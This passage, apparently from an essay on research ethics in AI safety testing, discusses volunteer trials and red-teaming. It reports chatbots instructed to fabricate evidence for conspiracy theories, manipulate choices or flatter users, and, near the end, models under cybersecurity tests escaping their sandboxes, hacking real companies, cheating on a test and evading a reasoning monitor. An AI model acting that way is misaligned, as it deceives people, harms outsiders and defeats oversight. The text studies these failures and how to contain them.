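Morrin and colleagues argue that mental health tests mostly judge single replies or short scripts, while the worst harm builds up over hundreds of exchanges. They cite a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after sending ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Even *SAFE-Teen* allows only 20 exchanges. Length matters partly because a chatbot's answers can get worse during a long conversation. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good answers about suicide and self-harm in later turns, though the October version was steadier.

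Testers could use longer scripts, and replay can begin late in a real conversation. But replay then tests how the new model handles a situation that the old model helped create. If the new model would have questioned a delusion on the first day, the conversation might never have reached that point, or it might have reached a worse one.

Some harms would not appear in a transcript, however long. Morrin and colleagues mention lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, which can all happen without the chatbot writing anything objectionable. Two people may type similar words in very different states of mind, and the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. To learn how a conversation affected someone, researchers have to ask how certain the person now feels, whether they will still consider contrary evidence and how they slept.

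A test of outputs can also count a harmful reply as a success. Many tests give full marks to a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request and recites a crisis number. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) share Morrin and colleagues' worry about chatbots that break off abruptly, and add that a refusal may make someone who has just confided in the chatbot less likely to seek help elsewhere. Their evidence is one user's account rather than a trial, so nobody knows how common this is. More transcripts of refusals won't answer that question, because the effect would come after the refusal.

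### Could better simulation make exposure unnecessary?

Simulated users will probably improve. To replace tests of safeguards on people, a simulator would have to predict how people's behaviour changes when the safeguard changes. Sounding human or matching how often people seek help would not be enough.

Suppose that 40% of real users seek help after the chatbot's old crisis response and 50% after the new one. A simulator that predicts 60% and 70% overestimates both rates but gets the 10-point gain right, so the company would choose the better response. A prediction of 45% for both would be closer to each true rate but wouldn't help the company choose between the responses. Huang's main simulator had a similar fault, since it pushed back at the same rate whether the chatbot challenged or agreed.

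To detect this fault, researchers must compare simulated changes with changes in real people, which they can often do without exposing anyone new. They could give a simulator both versions of the crisis messages from Koko's test and the Dutch trial, and see whether it predicts a gain in Koko's test and none in the Dutch trial. The simulator's training data may include those published results, so unpublished company experiments would make a fairer test, if companies would share them. Ordinary chat records are more plentiful but weaker evidence, because nobody assigned the chatbot's behaviour at random, and the users it challenged may have differed from those it agreed with.

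A simulator that passed the comparison would deserve trust for similar safeguards and users, but less for new kinds of safeguard or people whose reactions nobody has recorded. Car makers face the same problem with crash-test dummies. The dummies now take the place of people in crash tests, but engineers had to calibrate them using cadavers, volunteers in mild impacts and records of real accidents.

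Williams and colleagues likewise checked their forecasts against real traffic after each model's release, when people had already used the model. They could do this only because the forecasts were about what the chatbot writes, which the company records anyway. Those records do not show whether a suicidal user calls a friend after closing the app. To validate a simulation of such behavior, researchers would have to follow up real people with their consent, as Morrin and colleagues propose to do by linking donated transcripts to health records.

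Such follow-up need not put anyone in extra danger, since researchers can observe people who already use chatbots. But it covers only the safeguards those people have encountered. When a company invents a new safeguard, someone has to be the first to use it, and simulation can at best reduce the number of bad versions that reach that person.

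## Trials in which consenting volunteers meet a harmful AI

Volunteers who know they are in a study can be the first people to encounter a new safeguard or the harm it guards against. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams had volunteers talk to chatbots set up to lie, manipulate, flatter or behave like a close friend. These studies are the closest AI equivalent to medicine's challenge trials. Researchers who give volunteers a false belief also have to correct it.

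### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

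The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safety training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The second used ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and the results were similar, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant finished the conversation 99% confident.

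The third experiment tested a safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. False statements fell from 23% to 6% of the factual claims the chatbot made in favour of the theories. Belief rose by only 4.6 points, while the arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the chatbot didn't seriously argue for it, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by presenting true facts without their context.

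This was a weaker test of the safeguard than it could have been. Costello and colleagues recruited the second and third groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a chatbot with or without the instruction, and the third group was on average 11 years younger. Age probably doesn't explain the result, since the arguments against the theories persuaded both groups about equally. But random assignment would have removed the doubt without exposing more people to the harmful AI.

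In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Under the rule of necessity, a company could not justify a trial only to learn that GPT-5.2 refuses, because scripted prompts would show that. It would need to test people to find out that a chatbot restricted to true statements still raises belief a little.

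The researchers also wanted to know whether people would spread what they had heard. Getting people to publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical, so participants wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. Using mock posts also protected people outside the study, who had not agreed to read conspiracy theories.

### Did the correction work?

The participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent statement warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. They learned only afterwards that the researchers had told the chatbot to mislead them. The researchers measured a large effect despite the general warning, but they had no unwarned group to show how much the warning reduced it.

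MIT's ethics committee ruled the experiments exempt, a status reserved under US rules for research classed as low-risk. About half the participants were given arguments for a theory that was probably false, so the ruling is hard to defend unless the researchers could reliably undo the damage.

The researchers then debriefed participants, explaining what the study had really done in order to correct any false impressions. Participants whose chatbot had promoted a theory first read that the chatbot might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood this. A second chatbot then went through the transcript with them and rebutted the false claims. When they rated their belief again, it had dropped by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. The participant who had reached 99% confidence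 ended at 10%.

Few trials of this kind measure their own debriefing. The result is encouraging but has gaps. Participants gave their final rating straight after the correction, and Costello and colleagues report no later one. People who have just confirmed that a chatbot probably lied to them may also feel they ought to give a lower number. An earlier 2024 study by Costello and two colleagues gives some reason to expect the correction to last, because people whom a chatbot had talked out of a conspiracy theory still doubted it two months later. But a belief that a chatbot has planted might last just as long in anyone who closes the browser before the correction.

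The final rating also covered only the theory the participant had chosen. In the first experiment, the conversations that promoted a theory had increased belief in other conspiracy theories and raised trust in AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A participant may have left the study doubting the theory about aircraft but slightly more willing to believe other conspiracy theories.

### Manipulation with invented funds and charities

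For the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through crowd-working sites. Participants considered a choice between two investment funds, a choice between two food supplements, or a question of public policy. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it through manipulation, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The second group's chatbot also had a hidden goal, but the researchers did not tell it to manipulate people and told it not to deceive them. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

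The chatbots were most effective at changing financial choices. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot, 62% after talking to the one told not to deceive, and 35% after reading the cards. For supplements, the figures were 55%, 41% and 46%, so the chatbot told not to deceive did no better than the cards.

On public policy, the researchers also counted manipulative tactics. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two changed people's opinions about equally often. A company that tested only the chatbots' replies would have concluded that the milder instructions were much safer. That conclusion may have been right, because Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of opinion in the chatbot's direction, including any that people made for good reasons.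 Their study can't show how many people the chatbots manipulated and how many they simply convinced.

The team ran the same policy conversations with simulated participants, and manipulative tactics appeared more than twice as often as with real people. One advantage of simulation was that the researchers could push the model to behave worse than they would have allowed with a real person.

Participants faced more deception here than in the conspiracy experiments. Some were told that they were testing a new investment or health service. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the charities to which people could donate part of their bonus, and required participants to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't look the charities up. An internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation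 and had to take a quiz on it.

The participants gave all their opinions before this debriefing, so the study can't show whether the debriefing changed anyone's mind back. This may not matter much for the funds and supplements, since nobody can lose money on a fund that doesn't exist. But the policies were real, and included facial recognition by the police and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Someone frightened by a chatbot into opposing a policy may still oppose it after learning that the charity was fake.

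Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers must not cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured small, mostly imaginary losses as a proxy for it. This kept participants safe but left it uncertain whether the chatbot could talk people into risking their savings.

### Flattery and the other person in the quarrel

Flattery is harder to notice than a lie, and people tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot took their side about as readily as commercial chatbots do. On seven-point scales, those people were afterwards about one point surer than the other half that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair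 the relationship. The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about somebody else's conflict.

The participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. That is a problem for any trial that relies on volunteers to leave when something is going wrong, because a participant who is enjoying the conversation has little reason to stop.

The researchers asked about fairly minor conflicts to limit distress and keep people from revealing sensitive matters. This also limited the risk to the friend or relative on the other side of the quarrel, whom the consent form could not cover. If a participant decides not to apologise after all, the friend or relative is harmed too. To find out whether a debriefing had prevented this, researchers would have to ask participants again whether they meant to make amends, and ideally ask a few weeks later whether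 they had. Telling participants that the chatbot was built to flatter might not be enough, because they could accept that and still think they had been right in the quarrel.

### A month of daily conversation

Loneliness and dependence build up over weeks, and they involve no false claim that a debriefing could correct. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI studied both. American adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. The trial compared chatbot designs and did not test a safeguard.

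An outside institutional review board approved the study. The participants knew they were using ChatGPT and agreed to let the researchers study their conversations. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the team watched for extreme use but found none.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led them to talk more. The comparison between voice and text is stronger evidence because people were assigned to them at random. For a given amount of use, people with either of the two voices ended slightly less dependent than people with text, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This comparison is still imperfect, because the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for time removes part of the voices'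 effect.

The trial couldn't show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier, because every group used ChatGPT. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays might explain both changes. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that because field experiments affect the people in them, researchers owe those people a design from which society learns as much as possible. By that standard, the trial should have included a group that didn't use a chatbot.

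The study also ended with only 981 of its 2,539 participants, partly because the researchers excluded people who skipped too many tasks. The results would have left out anyone who stopped because the chatbot was making them miserable, along with those who got bored.

A British trial came closer to giving each volunteer a known dose, as medical trials do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a personal relationship more or less strongly, and assigned each participant to a fixed setting. The conversations still differed, but the team could compare people exposed to weak and strong versions of the same behaviour.

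Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and were due to return a month later, and 87% of them completed the study. Researchers who plant a false belief could therefore check after a month whether it persists. If the misled group still differed from the comparison group, the debriefing would have failed, whatever participants said at the time.

### Trials with people who are already ill

These trials drew on the general public, but trials of therapy chatbots recruit people because they are unwell, so crises among participants are a direct concern. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat mental illness. They enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited for access, and the users' symptoms improved more.

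The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. If a participant's message suggested a crisis, Therabot offered a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a bad reply, such as medical advice. The results therefore don't show how a similar chatbot would perform without monitoring.

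The trial excluded actively suicidal people, so it also provides little evidence of how well Therabot's crisis response works. The Dutch helpline could safely include such people in its trial because both groups received advice that encouraged them to seek help.

Evidence suggests that asking participants about suicide does not put the idea into their heads, though some ethics committees worry that it will. In 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported an experiment with 2,342 students at high schools in New York State. The survey included questions about suicide for a random half of them. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions reported suicidal thoughts since the survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who had seen the questions seemed, if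 anything, slightly better off. A 2014 review of 13 studies, led by Tommaso Dazzi, found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts.

Researchers can therefore ask about suicide before, during and after a trial. If they don't, they may not notice that a participant is in danger. They must arrange for someone to read the answers promptly and act on them. But these studies concern questions from researchers and clinicians, so they can't show that it is harmless for a chatbot to bring up suicide with the same person every night, or to keep pressing after they have refused help.

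### What the 2026 guidelines say about participants

Each of these teams had to work out for itself what it owed its volunteers, because researchers are only beginning to write common rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern validity: whether a trial measures what it is meant to measure, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support it. The fifth is that other people should be able to check the work. The guidelines still need pilot testing, and they focus on how well people perform tasks with AI's help.

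None of the principles covers the protection of participants, but a few of the guidelines do. Guideline 28 calls for approval from an ethics board and for informed consent, including a check that participants have understood. Participants should know that AI is involved and that the study will record what they do. Researchers should offer the control group access to the AI afterwards, which makes sense for a helpful tool but not for a manipulative one. Researchers who deceive participants need the board's approval and must debrief them.

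Under Guideline 21, researchers should list possible harms in advance, including over-reliance and psychological effects, measure them the same way in every group, and report all of them. They should also treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm, which would be a useful check on the MIT and OpenAI trial. Under Guideline 31, participants also need a clear way to withdraw, and researchers should interview those who do.

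The 33 guidelines are sensible, but a trial could follow all of them and still leave people misled. They require a debriefing after deception but not a check that it worked, so Costello and colleagues did more than they had to. The stopping rules in guideline 32 are about bad data. A trial would pause if too many people dropped out or gave identical answers, but there is no limit on how many participants may become distressed. The guidelines also call for stronger statistical evidence than is usual, which takes more participants. That matters little in a study of a writing assistant, but in a trial of a harmful chatbot it exposes more people to the chatbot.

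### What volunteers can't show

Participants in all these trials had little exposure to the AI. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, one of the longest, they averaged about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over a month and exchanged about 300 messages with it. The 16-year-old in California whose death Morrin and colleagues describe had sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages. Brief exposure can still give good evidence of danger, for example if a few minutes of conversation can shift a belief by a dozen points. But a month of light use without visible harm is poor evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who talks to it for hours every night.

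The volunteers also differ from the people who most need protection. They were adults, and many came from websites that pay people to take part in studies. In the first two conspiracy experiments, their average age was 59. Average results can also hide large differences among volunteers. Costello and colleagues estimated how much belief in a theory differed depending on whether a chatbot argued for or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least impressionable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most impressionable quarter, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A company also can't assume that a result from one country holds in another. In the Google DeepMind study, participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

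The researchers were also right to avoid some of the most worrying situations. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need study. A chatbot could do a volunteer the most damage in those settings, and a debriefing might do the least to repair it.

Finally, a trial's results apply only to the version of the chatbot that participants used. Researchers tested Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, on 700 women at high risk and reported in 2022 that it reduced their worries about weight and shape. The version they tested gave answers that people had written in advance. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, and in 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took it offline after users reported that it gave them dieting advice.

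## Adversarial testing: risks to the testers and to outsiders

The volunteers in those trials met an AI that researchers had already set up to lie or flatter, but red-teamers have to provoke the harmful behaviour themselves and then read the result. Companies use red-teaming to find a system's failures before users do, which moves some of the risk from users to testers. In 2026, several tests of AI hacking skills also harmed companies that had no part in them.

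### A red-teamer's working day

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe the work as a series of steps. The tester takes on a role, such as a racist, a sex trafficker, or an innocent user at risk (for example, someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice). She works out how that person might get something harmful from the system, tries it, and judges the reply. Then she records what she did and starts again.

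Preparing for a test can be as unpleasant as running it. One red-teamer told Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) about reading white supremacist blogs so that the team could use the writers' language on the model.

Content moderators, who remove harmful posts from online platforms, also see terrible things. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that they often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether a post breaks the rules, and may make thousands of such decisions in a shift. But moderators review what other people posted, while red-teamers ask for the harmful text themselves and try to get the worst reply they can. Zhang and colleagues found that the better testers were at this, the worse they could feel about themselves.

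Red-teamers spend less time on harmful content than moderators do. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, red-teamers worked with it for a median of 15 hours a week, about an hour and a half at a stretch. Of all respondents, most of whom were moderators, 61% worked with it for 30 to 40 hours a week.

### How strong is the evidence of psychological harm?

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming is a hazard to mental health. It says red-teamers report guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The paper contains no new data and relies largely on *AURA* and press accounts for direct evidence, including a Boston Globe article by two testers who expected to remember one gruesome image for far too long.

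*AURA* is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Only nine of the 67 did any red-teaming, and only four of those did nothing else. Of the 22 interviewed, seven did red-teaming and one did nothing else. On average, the 67 respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent longer with harmful content slept worse, but nine red-teamers are too few to show whether the same is true for red-teamers.

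The researchers then discussed their findings in workshops with 14 content workers. Moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral beliefs, was among the three problems participants were least likely to recognise. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence about red-teamers. Some testers do suffer, and anyone who found the work unbearable had probably quit before the survey.

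Most of the evidence therefore comes from other occupations. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 content moderators at one international company and found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material every day scored more than four points higher on a 40-point scale than those who saw it less often. An earlier, anonymous online survey found that 34.6% had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues cite 93.1% from a survey of 188 moderators, also led by Spence, but that figure is so far from the other two that it should be checked before it is relied on.

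Even the lower figures for moderators are hard to apply to red-teamers. Moderators usually spend more hours with harmful content, so their figures would overstate the risk to red-teamers, but they don't have to invent that content, which would make the figures understate it.

Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part is worse than watching, citing evidence that American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than others with similar exposure to violence. But those veterans had killed real people, whereas a red-teamer knows that the chatbot isn't a person. A closer parallel is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and showed some even when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that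 playing a villain to a chatbot is stressful, but it doesn't show that the stress lasts.

### Twenty testers, before and after

The best direct evidence comes from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful.

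Participants' distress rose during the task, on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. They also came away thinking that others valued their group less, although their own self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame, or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many felt empowered by protecting others like them.

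The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the insults from the effect of doing a hard task while researchers watched. The before-and-after scores can't show whether the distress outlasted the day, though nobody later reported sustained distress. The participants were also attacking a prejudice that had hurt them personally, which most professional testers do only some of the time.

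Testing an AI system for prejudice raises a problem of fairness. People who have faced a prejudice all their lives notice forms of it that outsiders miss, so a good red team needs them, but the work may also hurt them most. A red-teamer in *AURA* warned against using an all-white team and against repeatedly exposing colleagues to insults about themselves. A company could ask members of the affected group to design the tests and check a sample of the replies, and have others do the repetitive work.

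### Employee, research subject or both?

The participants in Kim and colleagues' study were research subjects, and a review board had approved the study. The advertisement warned them about offensive content, and the researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and afterwards everyone received a debriefing and contact details for free counselling.

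Few red-teamers can count on all of this. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a company's own employees have job security but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Outsourced workers have weaker protections, and volunteers get whatever the organisers choose to provide. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading language models at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023.

It is often unclear whether a red-teamer legally counts as a research subject, but if the company measures her mood or studies how she works, she is plainly a subject as well as a worker. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did this in 2022 when it hired several hundred crowdworkers to attack its chatbot and asked about their well-being. The workers felt positive about the task, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge.

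Unlike a research subject, who consents to a particular study, a tester who is an employee agrees to a job whose contents can change. One worker in Zhang and colleagues' workshops called their team's job description "absurdly vague". A subject can also leave without giving a reason, whereas an employee who turns down a topic may worry about her next performance review. An employer could come close to the research standard by asking for agreement to each topic and keeping refusals out of performance reviews.

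Kim and colleagues paid participants $38 for a session of up to two and a half hours, whether or not they finished. By contrast, crowdworkers whom a company pays for each successful attack have a reason to carry on when they are distressed, so the company should pay them by the hour. But employment can give testers a claim for injury, which research often doesn't. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that ruled a moderator's mental illness work-related, and a lawsuit by moderators that Meta settled. US research rules don't require researchers to compensate subjects they injure.

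Many red-teamers sign secrecy agreements, because a published weakness helps attackers. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements might not stop testers from talking about how the work felt, but a tester shouldn't have to guess. Her contract should state that she may describe her work to a doctor or therapist and report unsafe conditions to a regulator.

Aftercare tends to end with the study or the contract, although symptoms may last longer. One red-teamer in *AURA* said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning staff from outside firms. The company should offer help to everyone it exposes, for as long as the exposure could plausibly harm them. It makes little sense for a tester's protection to depend on the label in her contract. A company that takes the risk seriously would give her the better of the two sets of terms on each point.

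### Do the proposed protections work?

Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other professions. Actors use "de-roling" exercises to step out of a character, and a red-teamer could similarly keep a separate computer account for playing villains. War photographers monitor their exposure to disturbing images. Managers of therapists vary the cases each therapist takes. These proposals are sensible and inexpensive, but the evidence for them comes from those professions, and much of it is practitioners' experience.

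Counselling has a better-documented but mixed record. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used well-being services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering) but were not significantly less distressed overall. Those who feared that the service wasn't confidential were considerably more distressed than the rest. The survey can't show whether the distress came first, since distressed people may be more likely both to seek help and to distrust it.

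Offering support also doesn't protect people who don't use it. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists. Some people may have needed help and not asked for it. Pendse and colleagues cite survey evidence that moderators who talk to their coworkers tend to be less distressed, which is a good reason to schedule group debriefings instead of waiting for people to book an appointment.

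Some platforms let moderators blur images or remove their colour, though this doesn't help red-teamers who work with text. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, review earlier tests of these methods. In one, 76 moderators worked for two weeks with normal images and then two weeks with grey ones, and 37 did the same with blurred ones. Positive feelings rose with the grey images and fell with the blurred ones, which people found frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. Blurring could also backfire if people imagine something worse than what is there.

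Other tools address the guilt testers may feel about inventing harmful prompts. Some testers in *AURA* ran prompts from a prepared list, and one found it reassuring not to have thought them up. Software can also write the attacks, but someone has to read the responses. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes simulated red-teaming without human testers, but the researchers still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to interpret the results. Pendse and colleagues add that automation may leave people with only the strangest and most disturbing cases.

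Kim and colleagues combined screening, monitoring, a meditation break and a debriefing, and distress still rose during the task. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much worse it would have been without these measures. Companies with large red teams are well placed to test such measures. They could randomly assign half their testers to a group debriefing after each session and the other half to an extra break of the same length, with counselling open to all. Experts don't know which is better, so the trial would meet the ethical requirement of equipoise, and companies could ask testers for consent as they would any other volunteers.

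### Tests that reached real companies

A successful red-team test can endanger outsiders because it produces what the safeguard was meant to prevent. The simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* produced technical detail about making a poison, so the researchers published only shortened examples and kept the full record private. In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported that systems under test had themselves attacked outsiders, which is a less familiar danger.

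To measure how well its models can hack, Anthropic gives them a fictional target and a piece of hidden information to retrieve. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models in three such tests had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. Every model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests.

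The models caused real but limited damage. One got into a company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another put malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems.

Meta also confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agent, by contrast, got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on the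 test.

These tests had no human participants, so a review board that asked only about research subjects would have found nothing to review. The tests still put bystanders at risk, including the organisations and everyone whose data those organisations held.

### What the companies owed to the organisations they harmed

The testers' first duty was to contain the tests, just as researchers who deliberately infect volunteers must isolate them while they are infectious. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the internet connection was open. In one test, the invented company had the same name as a real website, which a quick search would have revealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

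Containment matters more here because Anthropic runs these tests without the filters it gives its public models. It has a good reason, which is to learn what the model itself can do. But Anthropic also says the filters would have blocked the attacks, so removing them took away a protection that outsiders unknowingly depended on. Anthropic did not need a real victim to learn what it wanted to know, and under the rule of necessity, no risk to outsiders was justified if a sealed network could have answered the same question.

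Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to have the model look for ways to escape it under close supervision. Testers must confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task may look for a solution outside the environment. They must also tell the model what it is not allowed to do, and monitor it with software that can end the test.

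Developers can't rely on the model to stop itself. In an Anthropic simulation with some features of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious software, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Some monitors are also unreliable. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviewed models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning.

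The companies also had a duty to notify their victims promptly. Anthropic identified the first three incidents by 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July, which is reasonably quick. But the earliest of the three dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it could reach at first had noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the January incident only in August. Nearly all the delay was in detection, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own case. A company that doesn't monitor its tests as they run cannot warn anyone in time, so the duty to give notice includes monitoring.

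After a company notifies the victims, it should repair the damage. Anthropic said in July that it was working with the two organisations to do this. At a minimum, a company in this position should list what its model took or changed, delete its copies, and pay for the investigation and recovery. The victim needs that list to warn its own customers. WHO's working group expected challenge trials to fully compensate injured volunteers who had agreed to the risk, and it would be strange to offer less to people who had not agreed.

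The developers' public reports varied greatly. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's first statement brief and vague, though Meta promised a full account after its investigation. Anthropic published dates, causes and one lightly redacted transcript, and withheld the victims' names to protect them. It also gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation.

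Anthropic had to correct itself as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident, so it then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A flawed early report was still better for the victims than a perfect one months later, but these corrections show why the company that ran the test shouldn't be the only one to judge what went wrong.

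So far, companies have largely decided for themselves how much to disclose. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

### The Menlo Report

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, gives computer security researchers ethical guidance for such situations, though it isn't binding on companies. It applies the three Belmont principles to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under this fourth principle, researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for what they do.

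The Menlo Report suits these incidents better than the Common Rule because it starts with everyone the research could hurt, not just its subjects. Security researchers often study machines without meeting the people who depend on them. The report therefore asks researchers to identify everyone their work might affect, including people it doesn't target, and to weigh the harm to each. It also tells them to plan how they will limit any harm and inform those affected. By that standard, Anthropic should have known before the first test whom it would contact if a model got out and who would pay for any damage.

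The guidance assumes that researchers choose their own actions. A researcher who scans a network can list the machines she will touch and ask their owners for permission. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, and one of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 targets that nobody had chosen. The developer can't get consent from owners it can't identify in advance, so it has to limit what the agent can reach.

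Some tests need internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access during its own testing, and reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. Anthropic now says that when a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, it will first work with the testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. If they can't, the Menlo Report's principles point to a narrower test, connected only to systems whose owners have agreed to the attacks.

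## Safeguards withheld from some users at random

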